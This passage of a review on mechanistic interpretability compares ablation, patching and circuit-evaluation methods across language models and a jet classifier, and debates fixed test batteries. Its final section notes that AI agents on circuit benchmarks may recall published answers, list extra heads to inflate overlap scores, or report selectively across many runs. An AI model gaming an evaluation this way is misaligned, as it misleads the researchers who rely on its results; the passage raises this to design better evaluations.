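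For each task, Xu selected small sets of heads by their attention patterns, then mean-ablated each set. The comparison was with ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. The procedure could be used in all 12 combinations of task and model, but the heads that mattered most usually differed between models. The table gives the set that Xu identifies as the leading one for each combination, and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from removing it:

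| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name movers, −18 |
| Range of years | Heads attending to the first year, −69 | Heads attending to the first year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in sequence | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads selected for attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
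| Person's city | Heads attending to the right city, +37 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

Removing previous-token heads lowered IOI accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. These differences are hard to dismiss because all three models gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on nearly every prompt.

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations share the same leading set with a similar effect, but OLMo and OLMoE match fairly closely on the city task. In some other combinations, the leading set is only slightly ahead. On the range-of-years task in OLMoE, removing eight previous-token heads lowered the score by 6.0 points and removing five task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6, a difference of 7 prompts out of 500. But removing the five heads had a slightly larger effect on the logit difference.

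In OLMo, removing the heads that attend to the first year reduced the logit difference by 1.98, from about 5.0, but lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of this effect.

The random sets show which results are specific to the selected heads:

| Task and selected heads | Model | Selected heads | Random sets, mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
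| Range of years, task-specific | Pythia | −69 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| IOI, name movers | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 |
| IOI, S-inhibition | OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 |
| IOI, name movers | OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 |
| Next in sequence, task-specific | OLMo | −81 | −57.5 ± 18.1 |
| Next in sequence, task-specific | Pythia | −38 | −21.0 ± 29.5 |
| Next in sequence, task-specific | OLMoE | −2 | −21.3 ± 31.7 |

On the sequence task in Pythia, the effects of ablating the random sets ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1. At least one random set did nearly twice as much damage as the selected heads, so the p-value is at least 2/11, or 0.18. Xu describes the selected heads' effect as 1.8 times the random average, but this ratio doesn't show how widely the random sets' effects vary.

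Xu attributes the variation to the first layer, where removing almost any five heads is destructive. This explanation fits OLMo, whose five selected heads were all in layer 0, but not Pythia, whose selected heads were in layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. A few unselected heads in those layers may matter a great deal, in which case the damage would depend on whether a random set includes them.

With only ten draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.09, which is too high to support a strong claim about any single result. The ten-draw comparison also leaves out the city task and the previous-token heads, which are the leading set in five of the 12 combinations.

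The results in Pythia come close to a double dissociation. Removing its previous-token heads ruined performance on IOI but had no effect on the range-of-years task, while removing other heads lowered performance on the range-of-years task by 69 points. There is no measurement of how removing those other heads affects IOI.

The 37-point gain on Pythia's city task shows that an attention pattern isn't enough to identify a useful head. Four of the five selected heads attend mainly to the first token, and removing any of the five alone improved accuracy. When Xu excluded heads of this kind and selected five others, removing them lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same correction failed in OLMo because it excluded the heads that were necessary for the task. Xu therefore recommends also ablating each selected head individually.

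In a side result, Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar prompts. The most likely explanation is a problem with Xu's GPT-2 run. The results for the three larger models don't depend on that run.

### Closure tests in dense and mixture-of-experts models

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, the same researcher, Xu (2026), also tested heads grouped without any task in mind, searching for heads whose attention becomes more focused on the same inputs. Xu then zeroed each group and compared the result with five random sets. A group passes this "closure test" if the loss rises, accuracy and the right token's logit fall, and at least one effect stands out from the random sets. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the right token, in nats.

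All four tests in the dense models passed, one of them weakly. The only test in OLMoE failed, because removing the heads improved the loss.

| Model and text | Heads | Change in loss | Change for random sets | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.83 |
| Pythia, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | 2.05 |
| OLMo, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 36.4 |
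| Pythia, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 1.95 |
| OLMoE, inputs used to find the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.64 |
| OLMoE, other inputs | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | −12.94 |

As Xu points out, the gap reaches 36.4 standard deviations only because the random sets barely differ from one another; the change in loss is smaller than in the first row. With only five random sets, the p-value can't fall below 1/6 in any row.

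The random sets are also less comparable to the groups on natural text. Xu drew them from the same layers as the group for the repeated sequences, but in the natural-text protocol they come from the whole model. The groups come only from the first two layers of OLMo and the first four of Pythia. Ablating early heads may do more damage in general, so part of the large gap could be due to depth.

OLMo got only 1% of the tests on repeated sequences right before any ablation, so we can learn little from the damage about how it performs the task. The five heads in the first row are also the five that Xu selected for the sequence task in the other study. Removing them harms both tasks, which suggests that they process the input in a general way.

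In Pythia on natural text, the right token's logit fell by 3.0 while the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers rebuild much of what the heads supplied. There is a simpler explanation. For each prompt, with zₜ as the logit of token t,

loss = log Σₜ exp(zₜ) − z_right

If z_right falls by 3.0 and the loss rises by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The competing tokens' logits therefore fell nearly as much as the right token's, so the right token's average log-probability barely changed. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that these heads matter.

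The OLMoE result shows that a group of heads can be statistically convincing without helping the model. Xu sorted the inputs by which experts they used, and found clearer groups of heads this way than in ten random divisions of the inputs. But removing the chosen group improved the loss, even on the inputs used to find it. Head ablation can still find useful heads in a mixture-of-experts model, since removing OLMoE's name movers in the four-task study did much more damage than removing random heads.

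### Disturbances of equal size

Replacing a component's output can do damage because the model loses information, or because the network is sensitive to any change at that point. Comparing the component with others doesn't fully separate these explanations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) separates them by disturbing the same component in two ways.

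MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the parts of an image in sequence. Mean ablation adds Δ = x̄ − x to a block's output x, where x̄ is the average output. For the control, Kousar and Zia shuffled the entries of Δ before adding it. For example, (3, −1, 0) might become (0, 3, −1). Both vectors have length √10, but adding the shuffled one no longer removes the block's output. "Size-matched" here means matched in the length of this vector, not in the number of components.

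In the smallest MambaVision model, mean-ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled control lowered it by almost the same amount. The average difference was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. After Holm correction, ablation did more damage than the shuffled control in only one of the 12 blocks, compared with five of 12 layers in DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention. Ablating a single MambaVision block does little damage, which leaves less room for a difference.

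The shuffled control can be too harsh. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a 10.1-point drop, compared with 1.4 points for the real ablation, possibly because shuffling moves large values into entries that are normally small. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that flips the signs of some entries without moving them or changing their magnitudes. This control led to the same conclusion for MambaVision.

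A single random shuffle can also be misleading. For the first block of Swin-T, another attention-only model, the difference between the real and shuffled damage was 1.65 points with one shuffle but averaged 0.32 points over ten.

Removing all six attention blocks together lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the drops from removing each block alone. Shuffling the changes in the same blocks, with one shared shuffle per stage of the network, lowered it by only 7.8 points. The blocks' content therefore matters, although ablating one block at a time mostly does not show this.

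Pair ablations need the same control. Of 66 pairs, nine interacted significantly after Holm correction, while about three would pass an uncorrected 5% test by chance. Kousar and Zia applied the same shuffle to both blocks for the four strongest pairs, and only one pair had a larger interaction than its control. An interaction that survives correction is unlikely to be noise, but two changes that push the residual stream in similar directions can interact regardless of what information they remove.

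### New inputs and new training runs

Even a task-specific effect may appear in only one search or one trained model. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit search three times on the same copying task with words of similar frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits. Yet the circuits worked about equally well on one another's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

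Changing the word frequency made little further difference. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either, was 0.385 for the same frequency range and 0.366 for different ranges. In the models trained on two rules, the overlap fell from 0.789 between circuits for the same rule to 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Accuracy fell from 0.999 to 0.577 when a circuit for one rule had to apply the other. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that two circuits use different mechanisms unless each also fails on the other's inputs.

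Heads recurred more reliably than connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer in the usual induction pattern were in the core shared by all five word-frequency conditions. Li and Subramani likewise found high overlap across prompts in heads and MLPs.

The search method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. In Li and Subramani's study, the circuits that two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while those that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

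Training the same architecture again changes the heads themselves. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 small architectures from different random starting weights, 50 times each for most of them and five times for those the size of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy, and averaged the similarity over copies. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from about 1.0 in layer 1 to 0.70 in layer 5.

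Middle layers were generally the least stable. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights in a separate step, made the heads of deeper models more similar across copies and barely changed prediction quality. In later layers, removing the less stable heads also tended to do more damage, although the correlations were small and noisy.

Similar attention doesn't guarantee a similar function, since two heads can attend to the same word and write different information. Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads, but they measured its stability with a different similarity score, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

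Xu compared only one trained copy of each model, so in light of their findings, some of the differences between Pythia and OLMo could be differences between training runs. Xu had earlier trained six copies of a 51-million-parameter model and found that the particular induction heads varied from copy to copy.

Xu compared different models and found different heads behind the same behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the wording of the prompts within one model and found one mechanism behind different circuits. Both results can be right. Bayat Makou and colleagues could run each circuit on the other's prompts, but Xu could not run that test because the models have no heads in common. The previous-token heads on IOI had opposite effects in Pythia and OLMoE, and a noisy search is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Running Xu's procedure on several copies of each model, trained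 from different random starting weights, would show how much of the difference comes from those weights and how much from the architecture and training data.

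## Can a fixed set of tests replace experiments designed case by case?

Xu could compare three models on four tasks because every model went through the same procedure. Few circuit studies allow such comparisons, since researchers usually choose their tests separately for each paper. Some researchers therefore want a battery, a set of tests fixed in advance and run the same way on every model and task.

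The argument for a battery has three steps:

1. Researchers choose their tests case by case.
2. The choice of test can change the conclusion.
3. Fixing the tests in advance makes results comparable and limits selective reporting.

### The argument and its objections

Few dispute that researchers choose their tests case by case. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers often define even faithfulness ad hoc, and that the word covers two goals: finding components that help the model do the task, and finding any component with a strong effect, including those that hurt performance. The negative name movers of GPT-2 small, for example, belong in the IOI circuit only under the second goal.

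Some of this variety is justified. Zeroing suits an engineer who wants to delete heads, while a researcher who wants to know how the model picks "Mary" over "John" needs a matched prompt. Mueller and colleagues add that the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name at all. A fixed set of tests with one replacement value would give comparable numbers, but for many studies they would measure the wrong thing.

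There is strong evidence that experimental choices change conclusions. Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of replacement value changes conclusions about published circuits. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had made the results incomparable. Shared tests might have exposed the problem sooner, but they might also have hidden it if they detected only half of the mechanism, because both teams would then have agreed on that half.

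Selective reporting makes false positives more likely. With three replacement values, three metrics and two sets of prompts, a researcher can choose from 18 versions of one ablation test. If the heads have no effect and the versions are independent, the probability that at least one gives p < 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or 60%. Real versions overlap, so the probability is lower, but still well above 5%. Huang's audit shows the value of committing in advance to which results will be reported, since the gap between copying and arithmetic shrank in the larger run that Huang had promised to report.

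A fixed set of tests can also miss the same kind of circuit every time. If any one of four heads is enough for a task, a researcher could correctly ablate every single head, pair and triplet and still conclude that none of the four matters.

A common protocol can also spread mistakes. If everyone used the same toolkit, an error like the one Huang found, zeroing after the output projection, would distort every study, and the agreement between studies would look like replication. But more people check shared code, and one correction fixes all later work. Lan and colleagues worry that passing a checklist could give researchers a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to be "guides, not doctrines" that set only minimum requirements and stay open to revision.

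### What researchers have fixed so far

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes the tasks, the models and the corrupted prompts. The tasks are IOI, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A private test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public IOI data, so entrants can't tune their methods to the test set.

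For each circuit C, Mueller and colleagues patch everything outside it with activations from the corrupted prompt and compute

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component patched. They measure f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and plot it against size. The area under this curve rewards circuits that do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 penalises any departure from the full model, so 0 is the best value. A circuit without the negative name movers can do better on the first score and worse on the second, which makes the choice between the two goals explicit.

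Both areas give little weight to small circuits. Suppose one method needs 1% of the connections to match the full model and another needs 10%, and neither recovers anything at the smaller sizes tested. Their distances from the full model would be about 0.01 and 0.07, so both would look nearly perfect even though the second method needs ten times as many connections.

MIB also shows that a benchmark can rank a method highly even if the method misses backups. Gradient-based attribution was among the best approaches for finding circuits, yet Chen and colleagues reported that gradient-based noising searches find no OR edges.

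Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, which runs six checks on any circuit:

- how well it works when everything outside it carries corrupted activations
- how well it works when everything outside it is ablated
- how much it overlaps with circuits found on other samples of the same data
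- whether its score survives paraphrases and other changes to the prompts
- whether it beats random sets of the same size
- whether it also works on a related task

The toolkit offers several ablation methods and reports each score separately, which partly meets the objection that no single replacement value suits every question. It also marks a score as invalid if the clean and corrupted runs perform nearly the same or the corrupted run does better. It compares the circuit with random sets of heads of the same size but doesn't match them by layer, so a circuit could score better simply because it contains more early heads.

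The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes four tests of whether a set of components causes a behaviour. The necessity test ablates the set. The sufficiency test ablates everything else. The interchange test swaps the set's activations between inputs that call for different behaviours and checks whether the output follows. The specificity test measures the damage to other behaviours. The review gives formulas for three of these, including

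necessity = 1 − m(set ablated) / m(intact model)

specificity = |damage to the target| / sum of |damage| over the target and the control behaviours

If ablating a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.3, the head's necessity is (3.5 − 2.3) / 3.5 = 0.34. But the formula works only for metrics that are positive when the model does well. Zeroing one of Huang's five heads lowered the average log-probability from −0.83 to about −1.24. The formula gives a necessity of about −0.49, as if removing the head had helped.

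The specificity score also needs care, because it means little without the number of control behaviours and the scores of random sets. Ablating Huang's heads damaged copying by 0.41 nats and arithmetic by about 0.27, which gives a specificity of 0.60. A set that harms all behaviours equally would score 0.50 with two behaviours and 0.10 with ten. The review calls its framework a starting point and acknowledges that its formulas are not the only correct ones and that any threshold would need testing.

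#### Standards for reporting

Other proposals leave the choice of tests open and standardise what researchers say about them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports the claim and list its assumptions. They also want researchers to test the main assumptions, or say what evidence would count against them, and to explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed.

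Patching assumes that the intervention doesn't activate a normally dormant route. A large effect can't confirm this, because the effect may have travelled along such a route. Researchers would have to block the other routes to find out.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of ten hand-picked papers, which one person coded. They report the same result for 30 papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't check the main text for such a section. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. A more serious worry is that authors would paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should learn to recognise empty statements, but this relies on the individual judgement that a standard was supposed to reduce.

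Lan and colleagues point to a precedent in biology. The MIAME guidelines set out the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. Such rules make studies easier to compare without requiring everyone to run the same experiment.

#### Checking results as they come in

Researchers often watch a score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks convincing. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it assumes a sample size chosen in advance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces it with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals Cₙ for which

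P(θ lies in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the true average score over a stated population of prompts and interventions, and δ is the accepted risk of error, such as 0.05. The researcher can check the results after every prompt and stop at any time. The researcher can also concentrate on cases that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation reweights them to match the original population.

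Asiaee tested this on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. A method that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 102 runs to establish that a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour, while a simpler bound needed 1,875.

Correcting for all 144 heads also requires only 2.3 times as many prompts per head. With a sample size fixed in advance, the simple bound requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) prompts for a margin of error ε, or 738 prompts for a margin of 0.05. Dividing δ among the 144 heads raises this to 1,732 prompts per head.

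The guarantee applies only to a circuit's score and doesn't show that the circuit is the right explanation. A circuit of three name movers recovered 0.964 of the clean behaviour, compared with 0.972 for the 13-head circuit, so a certified score of 0.90 doesn't distinguish them. Asiaee also limits each recovery to between 0 and 1, so a patch that makes the model worse counts the same as one that does nothing. This would hide the effect of a negative name mover.

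The table shows how these proposals relate to the four tests:

| Proposal | Single-head zeroing | Pairs and triplets | Path patching | Layer-wise patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIB | Not required | No | Scores circuits made of connections | Partly, in a separate track on where models hold particular variables |
| CircuitKIT | Can zero everything outside a circuit | No | Offers edge-by-edge search, but not as one of the six checks | No |
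| Four-part protocol | Fits the necessity test | Can ablate a set, but has no interaction score | Suggested as a method | Fits the interchange test |
| Certified Interventional Fidelity | Any bounded score | Any bounded score | Any bounded score | Any bounded score |

The first three standardize parts of an evaluation, and the last adds statistics to whichever test the researcher has chosen. None of them makes it routine to measure interactions between heads.

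### Adding interactions only when predictions fail

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) proposes fixing the rule for choosing the next test rather than the whole list of tests. The researcher starts with simple measurements, uses them to predict the results of new interventions, and moves to more complex measurements only if the predictions fail.

The general form is

y = Ax + w

Each row of A describes one intervention, for example by listing the heads it removes. The vector x contains the unknown effects of the heads, y contains the measured results, and w is the error in the linear prediction.

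Suppose removing heads 1 and 2 lowers the logit difference by 1.2, removing 2 and 3 lowers it by 0.9, and removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 1.1. If the effects add up, the three heads contribute 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, and removing all three should lower the logit difference by 1.6. A measured drop of 1.5 may be close enough to accept the additive description, but a drop of 2.4 would show that the effects don't simply add up.

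Erramilli's next step depends on the pattern of the errors. If every prediction is too large by the same factor, a single correction may be enough. If predictions fail only when certain heads are missing together, the researcher adds a term for that combination and tests it on further interventions. If the extra term doesn't help, they keep the simpler description.

#### Three groups of IOI heads

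Erramilli tried this on the three name movers, eight backup name movers and two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. One experiment removed whole groups of heads, using 128 pairs of names in eight versions of the prompt. Another removed 239 combinations of the 13 heads on one template and tested how well an additive model fitted to some combinations predicted the effects of removing the others. The model's average error was 0.386 points of logit difference.

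| Pair of groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zeroing | Fall in prediction error from adding the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 | 33% |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 | 2% |
| Backups and negative name movers | 0.5 | 0.52 | None |

The largest interaction is between the name movers and the negative name movers. With mean ablation, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.30, and removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.27. If the effects had added up, removing both would have raised it by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. Without the name movers, the negative name movers have little left to suppress. The damage is therefore superadditive even though neither group can act as a backup for the other.

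The stopping rule can exclude well-documented interactions. Adding the interaction between name movers and backups, the best documented in the circuit, lowered the model's prediction error by only 2%, so a researcher who required a 5% improvement would have left it out.

Erramilli explains that an interaction can be strong when whole groups are missing but matter little on average if few of the tested combinations come close to removing a whole group. The test even included extra combinations with at least two name movers missing, to make the backups easier to see. Adding interactions when the error requires them is therefore a good rule for predicting interventions like the ones tested, but a poor one for finding a mechanism that works only in rare conditions.

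Pairs weren't enough either, because a three-way interaction of 0.32 with mean ablation and 0.60 with zeroing remained after accounting for all three pairs of groups. The method can show which relations between known groups matter, but someone has to propose the groups first, and here they came from Wang and colleagues. Its advantage is that it tests only 239 combinations, 3% of the 8,191 ways to remove one or more of the 13 heads.

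### One run on a small model

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* comes close to running all four tests on one model. The model, which has four main layers with four attention heads each, classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. It has to decide whether a jet came from a top quark or is ordinary background. With only 16 heads, a researcher could afford nearly every low-order test:

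| Step | Number of runs | Possible decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test the intact model | 1 | Stop if it performs near chance |
| Zero each head | 16 | Note clear effects, but don't discard the other heads yet |
| Remove every pair and triplet | 680 | Follow up any joint damage that differs clearly from the prediction |
| Patch each layer's attention and MLP output | 8 | Continue only if the clean and corrupted runs differ enough to measure recovery |
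| Patch routes from each head to each head in a later layer | 192 | Keep a route if it changes the answer, not only the receiver |
| Test all sets with the same number of heads per layer | 96 | Compare the chosen set's rank with the others |

The total is 993 runs over the data, whereas testing every possible set of heads would take 65,536. The last row assumes a set of six heads like the study's, with two from layer 0, three from layer 1 and one from layer 3. The rules do not come from the study. It ran a smaller set of tests, and its results show why each step needs its own check.

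#### Zeroing heads and choosing six

The intact model had an AUC of 0.979 for ranking top-quark jets above background jets, so it easily passes the first test. The researchers then zeroed each head separately and kept the six most important as a candidate circuit. Zeroing the top two, head 1 in layer 0 and head 3 in layer 1, lowered the logit difference by 1.49 and 1.47, respectively.

The same six heads reportedly ranked highest in five independently trained models. This agreement is suspicious because heads in the same layer start out interchangeable, so nothing should make head 1 take the same role in every model. Even if every model used two heads in layer 0, three in layer 1 and one in layer 3, the chance that a second model used the same-numbered heads would be only 1 in 96. The five models may have shared their starting weights, in which case they are not independent evidence.

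#### A probable error in the pair ablations

The researchers removed all 15 pairs of the six heads and found the strongest interactions between heads in the same layer. They call these pairs redundant because the joint damage was smaller than the sum. The single damages, which follow from the reported sums, suggest another explanation:

| Pair (layer.head) | First head alone | Second head alone | Both |
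|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.3 and 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1.3 and 1.1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In all four same-layer pairs, removing both heads did exactly as much damage as removing the second one alone. The code probably switched the first head back on when it zeroed the second. A real effect would mean that removing head 0.2 as well as head 0.1 undoes half of the damage from removing 0.1. The 11 pairs from different layers didn't show this pattern, and their interactions were much smaller, between −0.44 and +0.02.

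A fixed set of tests should check after each joint ablation that both heads' outputs are zero. Without that check, the tests would reproduce the same false redundancy in every model.

#### Patching with almost nothing to recover

For patching, the researchers corrupted each jet by replacing its particles with those of another jet. The average logit difference was 0.021 on the clean jets and 0.089 on the corrupted ones. The denominator of the recovery score is the clean average minus the corrupted average, or −0.068.

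Patching head 0.1 lowered the average logit difference by 0.29 (4.25 × −0.068), but the paper treats the head's score of +4.25 as recovering more than the whole clean signal. The other scores, from −2.95 to +0.71, have the same problem. CircuitKIT's rule would have marked all of them as invalid because the clean score is lower than the corrupted one.

The clean average is probably close to zero because the sample mixes the two kinds of jet. Late in the model, top-quark jets had an average logit difference of about +3.7 and background jets about −2.5, so they largely cancel. Testing the two kinds separately would leave a larger logit difference for the patch to recover. A second way of corrupting the jets gave scores with the same signs, but the denominator of those scores was even smaller, so they are weak confirmation.

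The researchers also measured how patching one head changes another's output. Head 0.1 had the largest effects on later heads, ranging from 1.19 to 1.45 in the length of the output vector. This is evidence that the heads are connected, but not that the connection matters for the classification.

#### Keeping only the six heads

With the other ten heads zeroed, the AUC was 0.953, which the paper reports as 97.3% of the full model's 0.979. The circuit keeps 94.5% of the full model's margin over the 0.5 that guessing would give.

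Even 0.5 may be too low a baseline. A simple classifier trained on the particle embeddings, before any attention head is applied, reached 0.918, so the rest of the model may do fairly well without the main attention heads. MIB's formula corrects for this by subtracting the score of the empty circuit. If that score were 0.80, the six heads would account for 85% of the remaining gap.

Of 200 random sets of six heads, eight did at least as well as the circuit, so p = 9/201, or 0.045. This is modest evidence that the circuit's six heads are unusual. The random sets were drawn from all four layers, but the circuit has no heads in layer 2. Testing the 96 layer-matched sets would take fewer runs and be more informative.

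The researchers read out the answer at each depth instead of patching layers. Applying the model's own final classifier after the last main layer gave an AUC of 0.111, while a newly trained classifier gave 0.977. The AUC of 0.111 doesn't mean that the information was absent, since reversing the ranking would give 0.889. Neither classifier tests whether later layers use the information, but layer-wise patching would.

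Most of these problems came from missing checks on whether each number was valid, not from the choice of tests. The studies included ablations, patching, pair removals and random comparisons, much as a fixed set of tests would require. A common toolkit could add the missing checks with almost no extra work, and this is a stronger reason to standardise than having a common list of tests.

### When no single head has an effect

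A standard single-head test can fail on tasks that unfold over many tokens. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied how writing out reasoning steps helps Qwen2.5-0.5B solve short arithmetic problems. The clean run used an example that prompted the model to reason before answering, while the corrupted run used one that prompted it to answer immediately.

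The usual method swaps activations at matching positions, but a run that answers immediately has no reasoning tokens to match. The researchers therefore took each head's output at each reasoning token and patched it into the immediate-answer run just after the words "The answer is". They measured how closely the full next-token distribution then matched the clean run's, and how much of the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor returned.

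Patching one head at a time had no meaningful effect, so a fixed rule that stops after a null result would have ended the study. Instead, the researchers grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, such as verbs and numbers, chose the heads with the best scores in each group, and patched all the chosen heads together. This moved the output towards that of the clean run. Patching in random activations didn't have this effect.

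Activations from a different problem also helped, though less. They can't supply the answer to the current problem, so part of the effect probably comes from something more general, such as signalling that a number should come next. Zeroing the chosen heads reduced accuracy, but it also disrupted the model's ability to keep the example separate from the question and to produce numbers at all, which also suggests a more general effect. The heads matter for answering, but the evidence that they specifically carry reasoning is weaker.

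Dura and colleagues selected heads by their individual scores, after finding that patching heads individually had very little effect. A known weakness of this method is that a head that matters only in combination with others could have ranked near the bottom.

Computing time limits the alternatives. Testing every head at one reasoning token took 29.6 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, testing a 50-token explanation would take about 25 minutes, and testing 32 problems with explanations of that length would take about 13 hours. The model has 336 heads, so testing every pair would take about 83 minutes for each token.

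The jet classifier results suggest that a fixed set of low-order tests covers most of what a researcher would want to try first on a small model that gives one answer to one input. The reasoning study suggests that researchers working on a model that reasons over many tokens still have to decide which positions correspond, which activations to combine and what control to use. A fixed set can supply the first tests and the validity checks in both cases, but a null result should lead to a new experiment rather than the conclusion that no mechanism exists.

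### Agents that run the tests

Fixed tests are easier to automate than experiments designed case by case, so they suit AI agents. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for such agents, including one by Khan and colleagues on explaining circuits, but it is hard to decide what counts as a correct answer.

Published circuits are convenient for checking an agent's answers, but the agent may have read the papers, which is why Khan and colleagues left IOI out. Renaming the heads would make recall harder, but a capable agent might still recognise the task and look for the published roles.

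The answer key may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, the published connections of the IOI circuit are less well supported than its list of heads. An agent that reported different connections would score lower even if its circuit worked better. Bayat Makou and colleagues found several circuits for one copying task that worked about equally well, so overlap with any one of them is a poor measure of success. An agent can also increase its overlap by listing too many heads.

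Researchers can check an agent's answer with certainty on models trained to follow a known circuit, but the existing models of this kind may contain too few backup components and other interactions to test an agent on harder cases.

A better test would ask the agent to predict the results of interventions it hasn't run, as Erramilli does with unseen combinations of heads. The agent might have to predict the logit difference after five specified heads are removed, or say which pair of heads will do more damage when removed together than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Remembering a published diagram would help the agent less, and an agent that proposed an unusual circuit could still earn full marks if its predictions were right. The evaluators would need to include rare combinations deliberately, since an agent could miss the backup name movers and still predict most random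 combinations well.

Agents also make selective reporting easier, because they can try hundreds of prompts, metrics and replacement values in the time a person needs to try a few. Evaluators can limit this by logging every run, choosing the final test before the search begins, and using prompts the agent has never seen.
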